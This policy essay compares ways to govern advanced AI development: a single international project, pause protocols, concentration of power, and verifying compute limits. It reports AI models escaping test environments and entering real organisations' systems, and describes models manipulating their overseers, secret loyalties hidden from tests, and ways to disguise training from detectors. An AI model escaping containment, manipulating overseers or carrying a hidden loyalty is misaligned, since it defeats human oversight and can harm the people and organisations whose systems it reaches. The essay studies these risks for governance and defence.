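- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team would examine the safety work, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- **A geopolitics division:** Specialists separate from the developers would track foreign projects and plan for crises such as theft of the weights.
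- **A verification project:** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
- **A plan for automated research:** The board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up the work.

The pause protocols show how the safeguards would work together. Suppose a junior engineer sees signs that a model in training is trying to manipulate the people who oversee it. The engineer contacts a duty officer, who stops the run at once. The officer has had no contact with the model, so the model has had no chance to manipulate them. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams find the threat credible, the board and a senior official are told within several more hours. Training resumes only if the technical team convinces the board that it is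 safe.

Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse this power in an AI project, so to limit the damage she would require senior approval for longer pauses. Her model for urgent warnings, CRITIC, partly answers the worry about bureaucracy. In its first year, this American intelligence system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

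The board would also vote before training, after the main stage of training, before any internal use, and before the model received access to more systems or data. Each step would need a supermajority, so a divided board could not continue. In MacAskill's coalition, by contrast, the American majority might be enough to continue a training run.

Her limit on automated research addresses a danger that would exist even without rivals. If AI researchers made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work. A project without enough hours of human review would rely on AI systems to supervise one another.

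The board's independence would be hard to maintain. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting some members from outside safety organisations, since the project might already have hired most of the companies' experts. But if nobody else built frontier models, outside experts would gradually lose experience with comparable systems and depend on what the project showed them. Five companies could adopt nearly all the same safeguards without losing that outside expertise.

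Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training it. She therefore expects that a project following her rules would have to pause, delaying AGI until researchers made scientific breakthroughs. As with MAGIC's requirement for proof, the safeguards depend on the project's willingness to accept that delay.

The Manhattan Project suggests that a developer without close rivals may still risk catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project's leaders accepted a small risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead even though Germany, their original rival, had surrendered two months earlier and no other country was close to a bomb. The decision may have been reasonable, since physicists had calculated that ignition was all but impossible, but a very small group decided what risk everyone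 else would run.

### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026 several of the best-funded AI developers failed to keep models inside their test environments. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed cases in which models reached real systems, got around restrictions or behaved in ways their operators did not intend. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident OpenAI had seen.

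By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That may be less alarming than it sounds. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* explained that companies run models hundreds of thousands of times, and that some of the incidents happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, which the model could complete only by escaping, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

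Anthropic's own review covered more than 141,000 tests and found three cases in which models had entered real organisations' systems without permission, or about one in 47,000 tests. A single developer that ran as many tests under the same conditions should expect about as many such cases. Merging the companies would have reduced the number only if the merged company had run fewer tests or isolated them better.

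The way these cases were discovered favours having several organisations. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. That failure by a competitor prompted Anthropic to look for its own, and its review found cases going back to April. Two of the three affected organisations had not known about them. A monopoly would learn of its own failures directly, but it might not search as thoroughly without another developer's example, and a secret one might not tell anyone outside.

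Secrecy of this kind has been dangerous before. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The failures of 2026 show that money and technical skill do not guarantee containment. But they provide much less evidence about a laboratory like the one MAGIC proposes, whose important systems would have no internet connection, because the companies were competing and their test environments were poorly isolated. A developer with more time and stricter rules might have prevented all of these failures.

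However, physical isolation has limits. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, although the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. A secure AI laboratory would still need to bring in software and equipment, and its staff would talk to the model.

A single developer would also have to end the model's isolation to make it widely useful. MAGIC would eventually offer general-purpose systems, and MacAskill's project would sell access much sooner. A flaw that testing had missed would then reach everyone who used frontier AI, whereas with several developers it might affect only one company's customers.

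## Would one developer concentrate too much power?

A developer could avoid every accident and still cause a catastrophe, because an AI that does exactly what its owners want could help them rule everyone else. Tyranny is an existential risk only if it is permanent. Past dictatorships killed millions of people, but sooner or later the dictator died, lost a war or his soldiers stopped obeying him. A regime that could survive all of these might decide humanity's future permanently. That would be an existential catastrophe even if most people lived through it, because they could never choose a better future.

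Nobody can show that such a regime would last forever. Its leaders might quarrel, or become more generous once they had nothing to fear. But AI would remove some of the usual causes of collapse. A dictator could train AI systems to keep pursuing his aims after he died, and if no rival state remained, nobody could defeat the regime from outside.

### Ruling without willing helpers

In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the obstacle of people refusing orders. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so a very small group, or even one person, might stage a coup in an established democracy.

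*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes several ways a small group might get control of a military's AI. The military might train the systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Hackers might take over many of them at once. Or a developer might give its AI a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served the developer when it mattered. If that AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

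Civilian power depends on cooperation too. Amazon needs about 1.5 million workers to find their work at least acceptable. Governments need taxpayers, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would largely disappear. Elections might continue, but events could move so fast between them that voters would have little influence.

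Power is still fairly widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and mature democracies almost never have coups. 80,000 Hours also allows that progress might slow before anyone gained a decisive lead. It says competition might instead keep good AI available to everyone, but a single developer would remove that competition.

### The first project as a world government

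Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how a project could end up governing the world without anyone planning it:

1. Developers learn to make AI follow instructions reliably.
2. The project has to decide whose instructions come first, and the obvious choice is its own governing board.
3. An intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence before anyone else can catch up.
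4. The board can use the superintelligence to build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed or stop anyone from developing a rival. It might give power back, but only if it chose to.

Most of the uncertainty is in the third step, which requires progress to be very fast, continue for a long time and happen almost entirely inside one project. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows whether this would happen, but that the evidence does not rule it out.

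They think a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No higher authority could do this to a national project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights. A coalition would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. The coalition MacAskill favours is therefore the developer most likely to become a world government, and the two authors' recommendations are mostly about making such a government tolerable.

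They want governments in charge, because company boards are not designed to control political power and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. Several democracies would share control under a temporary arrangement, since people will probably design a better permanent one after more thought and with AI's help. Countries would have fixed votes, so that none could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country, people in each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power as Americans.

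MacAskill and Hadshar stress that all this follows from taking one scenario seriously, and that other considerations might outweigh it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of their note posted on LessWrong, they give the example that a government-led project might concentrate power more, because governments face fewer checks than companies.

That version also contains a simple model of the benefit of sharing control. Suppose the leader of any democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to rule alone. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2^*n*. The risk falls from 20% with one leader to 0.16% with four.

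The 20% is a guess, and the multiplication assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent. If there were a 2% chance of something that corrupted all of them at once, such as a secret loyalty in the AI that advised every government, the risk could never fall below 2%, however many countries joined. A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* makes a related objection, that democracies have never had to control anything like this and that a global system should be able to survive several failures at once.

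It matters even more that *n* is the number of governments whose help an aspiring dictator would need, which may be smaller than the number whose votes the treaty requires. MacAskill's main proposal requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, which in this model gives a risk of about one in 16,000. But if the American president could seize the data centres and run the AI without the allies, *n* would be 1 and the risk would still be 20%.

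### The case for keeping several centres of power

In the 2024 note for Forethought that tentatively opposed a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar gave three ways in which one would concentrate power:

- **Fewer experts outside:** Competitors have the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. Without them, a project could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its AI.
- **Less access for everyone else:** Competing companies have to sell their best models or lose customers. A monopoly could keep its best models to itself, which would leave the rest of the world much weaker.
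- **Closer ties to the government:** There is only one president, who can be closely involved in only so many projects. A single project would probably be less independent of the White House than several would.

A project could license other companies to adapt and sell its models, and it could accept legal limits on lobbying or buying media companies. Davidson and Hadshar think these measures would help, but less than real competition. A monopoly could stop licensing by changing its policy, whereas a company with competitors might not survive if it stopped selling its best models. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan with a good way to make a project respect the checks on it once it had enormous power.

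Their conclusion also depends on how they weigh the risks. Both put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% and believed a monopoly would greatly reduce it might accept the additional risk of dictatorship.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a successful monopoly to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner power over the world and corrupts even those who mean well. He deliberately presents only one side. He argues, among other things, that gaining the power to take over the world is wrong in itself, because it leaves everyone else dependent on the project's goodwill, like a slave with a kind master. He thinks an international coalition would be better but might still lack legitimacy, particularly if progress was too fast for citizens to consent.

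The rest of his argument is about how people behave when they have power. Most of us have selfish motives as well as generous ones, and we act decently partly because others reward us for it. People who controlled a monopoly on AGI would no longer need anyone's approval. Their subordinates might hide bad news from them, and the project would attract people who wanted power. Even a well-meaning board would have a reason to delay giving power away, because it could always do so later.

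Cotton-Barratt thinks two or three projects would remove much of the danger, since each could punish the others for bad behaviour and their customers would be in a stronger position, though the projects might also collude. One reader of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* objects that OpenAI has acted against its own charter and other powerful organisations have not stopped it. In a later comment on the page, Cotton-Barratt says he would now mostly direct people to more substantive research. The essay gives good reasons to worry about a monopoly, but it cannot show that a monopoly is more dangerous than a race.

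#### Different alternatives, different conclusions

The disagreement within Forethought is smaller than it looks. MacAskill mainly compares his coalition of nine governments with a project run by the United States alone, while Davidson and Hadshar mostly compare one project with several regulated companies. Someone could consistently believe that the coalition would be safer than a US-only project and that several companies would be safer than either.

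MacAskill and Hadshar expect the American government to take over any private company that is about to build AGI. If they are right, leaving the work to companies only postpones a national project, which the government would then set up in a hurry and without allies. Davidson and Hadshar deny that a takeover is inevitable, because a government can get what it needs through defence contracts and partnerships. Training may become so expensive that few companies can afford it, but the market can support at least two companies if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

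Governments have not nationalised the developers of other military technology. Lockheed Martin and Boeing are still private companies, though fighter aircraft were never likely to make either of them more powerful than the state.

### Would the checks hold against the host government?

The hardest test for MacAskill's checks is a host government that decides to seize the project, and the assessment here goes beyond his proposal. For example, the American president might control the army and police, have half the project's chips on American soil, and use a superhuman AI to help plan the seizure. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that a highly automated developer may be easier to seize, because the new owner needs fewer employees to cooperate. MacAskill's project would automate much of its own research, so it would become easier to take over as it became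 more valuable.

#### Voting rules

Voting rules cannot physically stop soldiers from entering a data centre. They work when the people who carry out orders refuse any that the vote did not authorise, and the project would need fewer and fewer people to carry out orders.

The AI itself might refuse an illegal order, as the KGB unit did in 1991, if it had the right values. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal would let members constrain the AI's values, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. This may be the most promising check, but developers do not yet know how to instil values reliably enough. A government that had the weights could also try to train those values out. And under the draft treaty, members could change the constraints with a two-thirds vote, which the United States might be able to pass alone.

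#### Shared kill switches

The host government could block the allies' signals to switch off the American data centres, because it controls the buildings and the cables. A switch that stopped the chips unless they regularly received approval, like the one Bostrom describes, would be harder to bypass. The government would have to alter the chips, which might take weeks or months unless its AI had already found a way round the lock.

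In the version that MacAskill thinks the United States might accept, each founder can destroy only its own chips. If the United States seized the project and the allies destroyed their half of the chips, the United States would still have the other half and no other member would have any. The allies would do better to keep their chips and run their own AI on them. The threat to destroy them would be useful mainly before a seizure, while the project still needed all its chips for training.

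#### Split model weights

Dividing the weights among the founders would give the allies some time if no complete copy existed in the United States. A government that already had the code and staff could still train a replacement. If the original run took three months on all the project's chips, a new one would take about six months on half of them. The allies could use those months to stop exports of chipmaking equipment and rally opposition inside the United States.

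But the US government could copy any model already running in an American data centre. To gain the six months, the founders would have to run their most capable models only outside the United States, or on chips that could keep the weights secret from whoever physically held the chips. Washington would find the first option hard to accept, and nobody can be confident that the chips would stay secure against a superhuman system.

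#### Limited terms

A time limit on an AGI project relies on someone else being strong enough to enforce it. The six-month limit on Roman dictators had the same weakness. It held for about three centuries, but failed when Sulla, and later Caesar, had armies loyal to them personally.

If the treaty lapsed at the end of its term, the United States would keep the data centres on its soil and its allies would lose their votes. The allies would be safer if the chips were designed to stop working unless members reached a new agreement, but the United States might disable that mechanism. A term ending five years after AGI is also far too long for the scenario that worries MacAskill and Hadshar, in which one project gains a decisive lead within months. A deadline before the project trained its first AGI would let members renegotiate while the United States still needed them.

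#### Outside auditors

Auditors are much more useful against a secret seizure of power than an open one, which they can only report. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties, and an auditor who found one before the army used the system could prevent a coup.

Guarding against a secret loyalty requires auditors who can find it. If the project has the world's only superhuman AI, outsiders have to look for the AI's hidden aims with weaker tools or with the project's own models, which may share the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty at one company would affect only a third of the drones, and the rest could resist. This safeguard would be impossible if the whole world had a single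 developer.

Most of these checks would work better before the project had a superhuman system. After a seizure, the allies' best protection would be a comparable AI of their own, with the chips and staff to run it, on territory the United States did not control. A coalition could provide this protection by letting several members hold complete copies of the weights. But thieves could then steal the weights from several places, and several governments could each start a competing project. The more a coalition protected its members in this way, the more it would resemble several developers under an agreement.

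### One project for the initial training only

Forethought suggests a compromise for the West that would keep a single project but give it much less to control. The project would do only pre-training (the main stage of training) and safety testing. Private companies would get access to models almost as good as the project's best, adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them.

In principle, this combines the main advantages of both approaches. Only one Western organisation could carry out the largest training runs, so it would have no Western rival to race. The project could not charge monopoly prices, because the companies would compete on price and quality. It also would not be allowed to use superhuman AI for lobbying or propaganda.

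The project would still have the most capable models and would probably need AI researchers for its own work. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside it even if it obeyed every restriction on sales. Cotton-Barratt considers a similar design and warns that whoever decides which companies may adapt the models would still be a single point of control. The host government could take over that role or order the project to stop sharing.

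This design leaves the training after the main stage to competing companies, so racing might also continue there. The agreement would need to limit that training as well.

Another proposal from Davidson and Hadshar could strengthen the compromise. They would require a leading project to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If computing power doubles every six months and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so competitors would be about 11 months behind. MacAskill mentions that algorithms could improve by a factor of 100,000 in a year during an intelligence explosion. A tenfold gap would then amount to less than two and a half months.

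The rule would therefore shorten the lead, measured in time, just when progress was fastest. If the host government seized the project, a foreign company would still have any weights it already held, but not access through the internet. But selling weights would also spread dangerous models to more places and take away the time that a monopoly was supposed to have for a pause. The design protects against dictatorship largely by giving up some protection against theft and misuse.

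### Government powers under limits and halts

Leaving several developers in place does not by itself prevent a takeover by a state. Five American companies might expose one another's secret loyalties, and a government would find it harder to quietly seize five companies than one. But all five are subject to American law and police, so they offer much less protection against the American government than against one another. Only developers in other countries could prevent the American government from having the world's sole superintelligence, and the two leading countries would then be back in a race unless their agreement held.

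A compute agreement also gives governments new powers. Officials would know where large numbers of chips were, who was using them and what companies planned to train. They could misuse licensing to favour a loyal company or punish a critical one. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* warns that a regulator which forces its way into the development process might itself become the centre of power. A regulator could also create a single developer, without any treaty to establish one, by rejecting every other company's safety case.

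Separating these powers can reduce the danger. One body could license training runs, another could hold the chip registry, and courts could review refusals. Inspectors from other member states would make favouritism harder to hide. Such divisions work reasonably well in banking and nuclear safety, but regulators in those fields don't oversee a product that could help their government replace the courts.

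A halt treaty would go further, because governments would monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that power would become far more concentrated without a halt. A private company, perhaps in partnership with parts of the government, would probably build superintelligence with minimal public oversight. If the company could control it, a few people might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and nobody could remove them. A halt would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions.

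The hostile host government test supports much of that reply. Under a halt, a president who wanted to become a dictator could harass scientists and shut down critics' data centres, but would have no superhuman AI. The president would still need soldiers, officials and judges, any of whom could refuse. The abuse might be severe, but voters or a later government would have a much better chance of ending it. Democracies have already survived extensive government surveillance and restrictions on publications about nuclear weapons.

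The protection is incomplete because MIRI's agreement would let people keep running existing models. A government can read everyone's messages or recognise faces in a crowd without superintelligence, and current AI may already be good enough to make a police state more effective. States would have to restrict those uses through other laws, which an authoritarian member would not pass.

When the alternative is strict licensing rather than an unregulated race, a halt has the advantage mainly if licensing would fail to stop the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that it would fail.

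A halt would concentrate power over other countries in a different way, because the United States and China would decide together which research to allow and when the world could resume building more capable AI. Each would also keep large data centres on its own territory, and either government could take over its sites and begin training while everyone else was still obeying the ban.

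## Can the ban or the limits be verified and enforced?

If a government expelled the inspectors and took over its own data centres, other states would know it was cheating. They also need to be able to detect secret cheating, because a state that obeys a limit while its rival ignores it may only weaken itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether governments accept an agreement can depend on whether they can check compliance with it.

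### What inspectors would have to show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

- Did developers train and run the models they declared, in the way they declared?
- Do those models meet the rules, for example by passing the required tests?
- Do the declared jobs account for all the computing done in known data centres?
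- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

A cheat would choose whichever question the inspectors were worst at answering, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part.

A halt treaty and the ban that protects a single developer both depend mostly on the last two questions. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips training a new model outside the permitted laboratory has found a violation. Under a compute agreement with several licensed developers, the inspector also has to establish which model it is, whether the run matches the size stated in the licence, and whether the company did the required tests. That takes much more access to the company's code and data.

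One developer is therefore easier to police, but the advantage is limited. Member states would still have to answer all four questions about the developer, although at one organisation instead of five. Other data centres would also stay open, because MAGIC and the halt treaty would both let companies keep running permitted models. Those models often run on chips that could also train forbidden ones, so inspectors would have to watch those chips too. For any given limit, a hidden data centre is as hard to find with one permitted developer as with several.

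### Following new chips from the factory

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the methods in eight proposals and asked when each would stop working. They expect tracking new chips to work today because few companies can make the parts. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its installation at a monitored site. If they could not track a factory's output, states would stop production there.

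Verification depends more on access than on new technology. According to Scher and colleagues, today's AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China has a growing chip industry of its own, so verification would fail if Chinese factories did not admit foreign inspectors.

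Building a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because such factories are so large and complex. It would become more practical if simpler chips were enough to break the limit.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to account for. By 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total, but it had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Some may be in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

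A million missing chips are unlikely to be in one place, because that many H100s would need about as much electricity as a large city. Smaller sites are harder to find. At 10,000 H100s, the cooling equipment still looks unusual for the size of the building. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its test sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. It missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

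The level of the limit therefore matters more than the number of developers. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, so at half its capacity it performs roughly 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many H100s a cheat would need to reach various limits within a year.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 63 | Almost nothing; a container with ordinary air conditioning |
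| 10^25 FLOP | 630 | Chillers of a common commercial type |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6,300 | A demand for about 6 megawatts, somewhat below the reliable range of satellites |
| 10^27 FLOP | 63,000 | Cooling towers and a demand for about 60 megawatts |

Enforcing the 10^24 FLOP limits in MAGIC and the halt treaty would require finding very small sites. MacAskill's coalition would allow training runs up to 10^27 FLOP, which would make the search much easier but also permit far more capable models.

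Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement that will fail first as limits get lower. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state took trouble to conceal it. But their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cheat might also split a large training run among several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for suspicious buildings.

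#### The cluster that nobody watches

The 16 H100s that the halt treaty would leave unmonitored perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second at half capacity. At that rate, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs starts, and about four years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

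Ten such clusters working together could finish in about five months instead of four years if dividing the work didn't slow them down, so they would have to keep the project secret for much less time. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, which would make this arrangement illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that ten clusters that each looked legal were connected.

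Finding every cluster above the allowance would also be slow. The treaty gives governments 120 days, but the timetable in its appendix allows up to two years to find sites with 16 to 100 H100s. Officials would cover sites with more than 10,000 on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth.

### Inspecting known data centres

Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart say that these inspections could start immediately if states granted access. Inspectors could also verify that idle chips stayed off, which is the most reliable check. The halt treaty would require chips to stay off unless inspectors could tell what the chips were being used for.

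States will resist inspections that expose their secrets. An inspector with full access to a frontier data centre might copy model weights or learn how a military uses AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that shows each side that the other is obeying the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow fewer foreign visits and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but it weakens human checks at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools can make AI agreements credible without exposing such secrets.

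### Telling training from use

The same chips can answer customers' questions or help train a new model, but the two uses draw electricity in different patterns. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power demand rises and falls regularly. Answering customers' questions produces a more irregular pattern.

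*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a method from sonar to follow the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm drifted. The power meter can sit outside the building's computer systems, where the operator cannot tamper with it. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

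They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle so much that the rhythm blurred. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, models trained this way also needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to learn equally well. The day-long check had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors checking 1,000 data centres would get about one false alarm a day.

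These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre with thousands of chips. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. It might also miss some training, because developers now do part of a model's later training by having it generate answers and scoring them, which resembles ordinary use.

Sensors closer to the chips record more detail, but they are harder to install and protect. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which readings from the chips' own counters identified training 98.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an NVIDIA H200 chip with current sensors attached, a much smaller task than monitoring a whole data centre.

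Limiting the connections between chips could prevent forbidden training, not just detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The limits would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication, and the halt treaty would restrict research on those methods.

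#### Checking a licensed run

Under a ban, inspectors mainly need to know that nobody is doing a large training run, and a power meter may be enough to alert them to one. Under a licence, they expect training and have to find out whether it is what the company declared. Baker and colleagues describe one way to do this. The company keeps a record of its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of it on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done.

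Inspectors have to account for computation very accurately if the limit is low. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half capacity performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors could not account for 1% of that, the missing work would be enough to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP, though not one of 10^26. A strict ban therefore loses some of its advantage at any large data centre that stays in use.

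Clusters that rival states both trust do not exist yet, and building them would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to avoid part of the problem by fingerprinting all data entering or leaving a cluster. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round most of the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

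### Devices on the chips

Chips could one day report their location or keep a record of their work that the owner could not change. A chip might prove its location by replying to servers around the world, since signals take longer to travel further. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key to show that the reply is genuine. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else, and existing chips probably cannot protect a key from a government that physically possesses them.

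In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such devices and expected secure versions to take another two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take one or two years more. Less secure versions could be ready in months and might stop a smuggler, but probably not a government.

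These devices would help a compute agreement most, because they could show what each chip was doing without an inspector present. An agreement that has to start before they are ready will depend on on-site inspectors and cameras.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple and close to ready. A secret project needs engineers, technicians and builders, any of whom might talk. If each person who knew about a project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. The chance would be lower if a government chose loyal staff and threatened their families.

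The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn how large it was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His defection shows the value of whistleblowers, but it came 17 years after the treaty was signed, and a delay that long would be too late for an agreement on AI. AI systems that do research would also reduce the number of people who have to know about a secret project, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

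A single developer might help a little here. If most of the world's frontier researchers worked in one organisation, intelligence agencies would notice when some of them left and took no other job. But researchers who never joined would be no easier to watch.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Because better algorithms need less compute, an agreement has to lower its compute limit every year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so a limit of 10^24 must fall to about 3.7 × 10^22. If they improve sixfold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 216, and the limit must fall to about 4.6 × 10^21.

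Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and others, which gave an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Some estimates include roughly another threefold gain from improvements made after the main stage of training, for a total of nearly tenfold. The last column of the table shows how soon the 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the lowered limit.

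| Improvement in algorithms per year | Where a limit of 10^24 must be after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 54 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 7 days |
| 10 times | 10^21 FLOP | 35 hours |

With sixfold progress, a small group could do in a week what would have taken it four years when the agreement began. Governments would then have to monitor groups of two or three chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

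Higher limits have the same problem a little later. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year takes 63,000 H100s at first. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, fewer than 10,000 would be enough after about 20 months, or after about a year if it grows sixfold annually. The site would then be too small for satellites to find reliably. Faster chips would shrink it further.

Setting the limit well below the dangerous level would give governments time before they had to lower it. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that it would fall below any limit.

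Algorithmic progress is a serious weakness in any compute agreement that leaves research unrestricted, because the licensed companies would themselves find the improvements that made their limits obsolete. A halt that also restricted research should last longer, if governments could enforce the restrictions. A single-developer arrangement would fall somewhere between the two. Fewer people would be working on better algorithms, and they would keep their results secret, but a leak could let outsiders train dangerous models on chips that inspectors had never needed to find.

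### When a state leaves openly

Detecting a violation does not stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how states should respond when they find one, and Baker and colleagues mostly leave enforcement aside.

The time to respond could be short. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s and ran the chips at half capacity, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days and 10^27 in under eight months. Nobody knows whether either amount of computation would be enough to create superintelligence.

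Scher and colleagues would lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips the world makes each year and by requiring American and Chinese consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. They would also gather chips at a manageable number of sites, which other states could watch more easily and disable if necessary.

#### What a joint project leaves behind

A joint project would probably shorten the breakout time for any state that seized it, though the verification studies give no estimate of how much. That state would have trained staff, working data centres and perhaps the weights of the world's best model, which it could use the same day. By contrast, a state that abandoned a long halt would have old models and researchers who had spent years on other work.

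MAGIC reduces this danger by putting its laboratory in a neutral country and telling employees only about their own part of the work, but scientists who returned home could still take valuable knowledge with them. MacAskill's coalition is more exposed because half of its chips would be in the United States.

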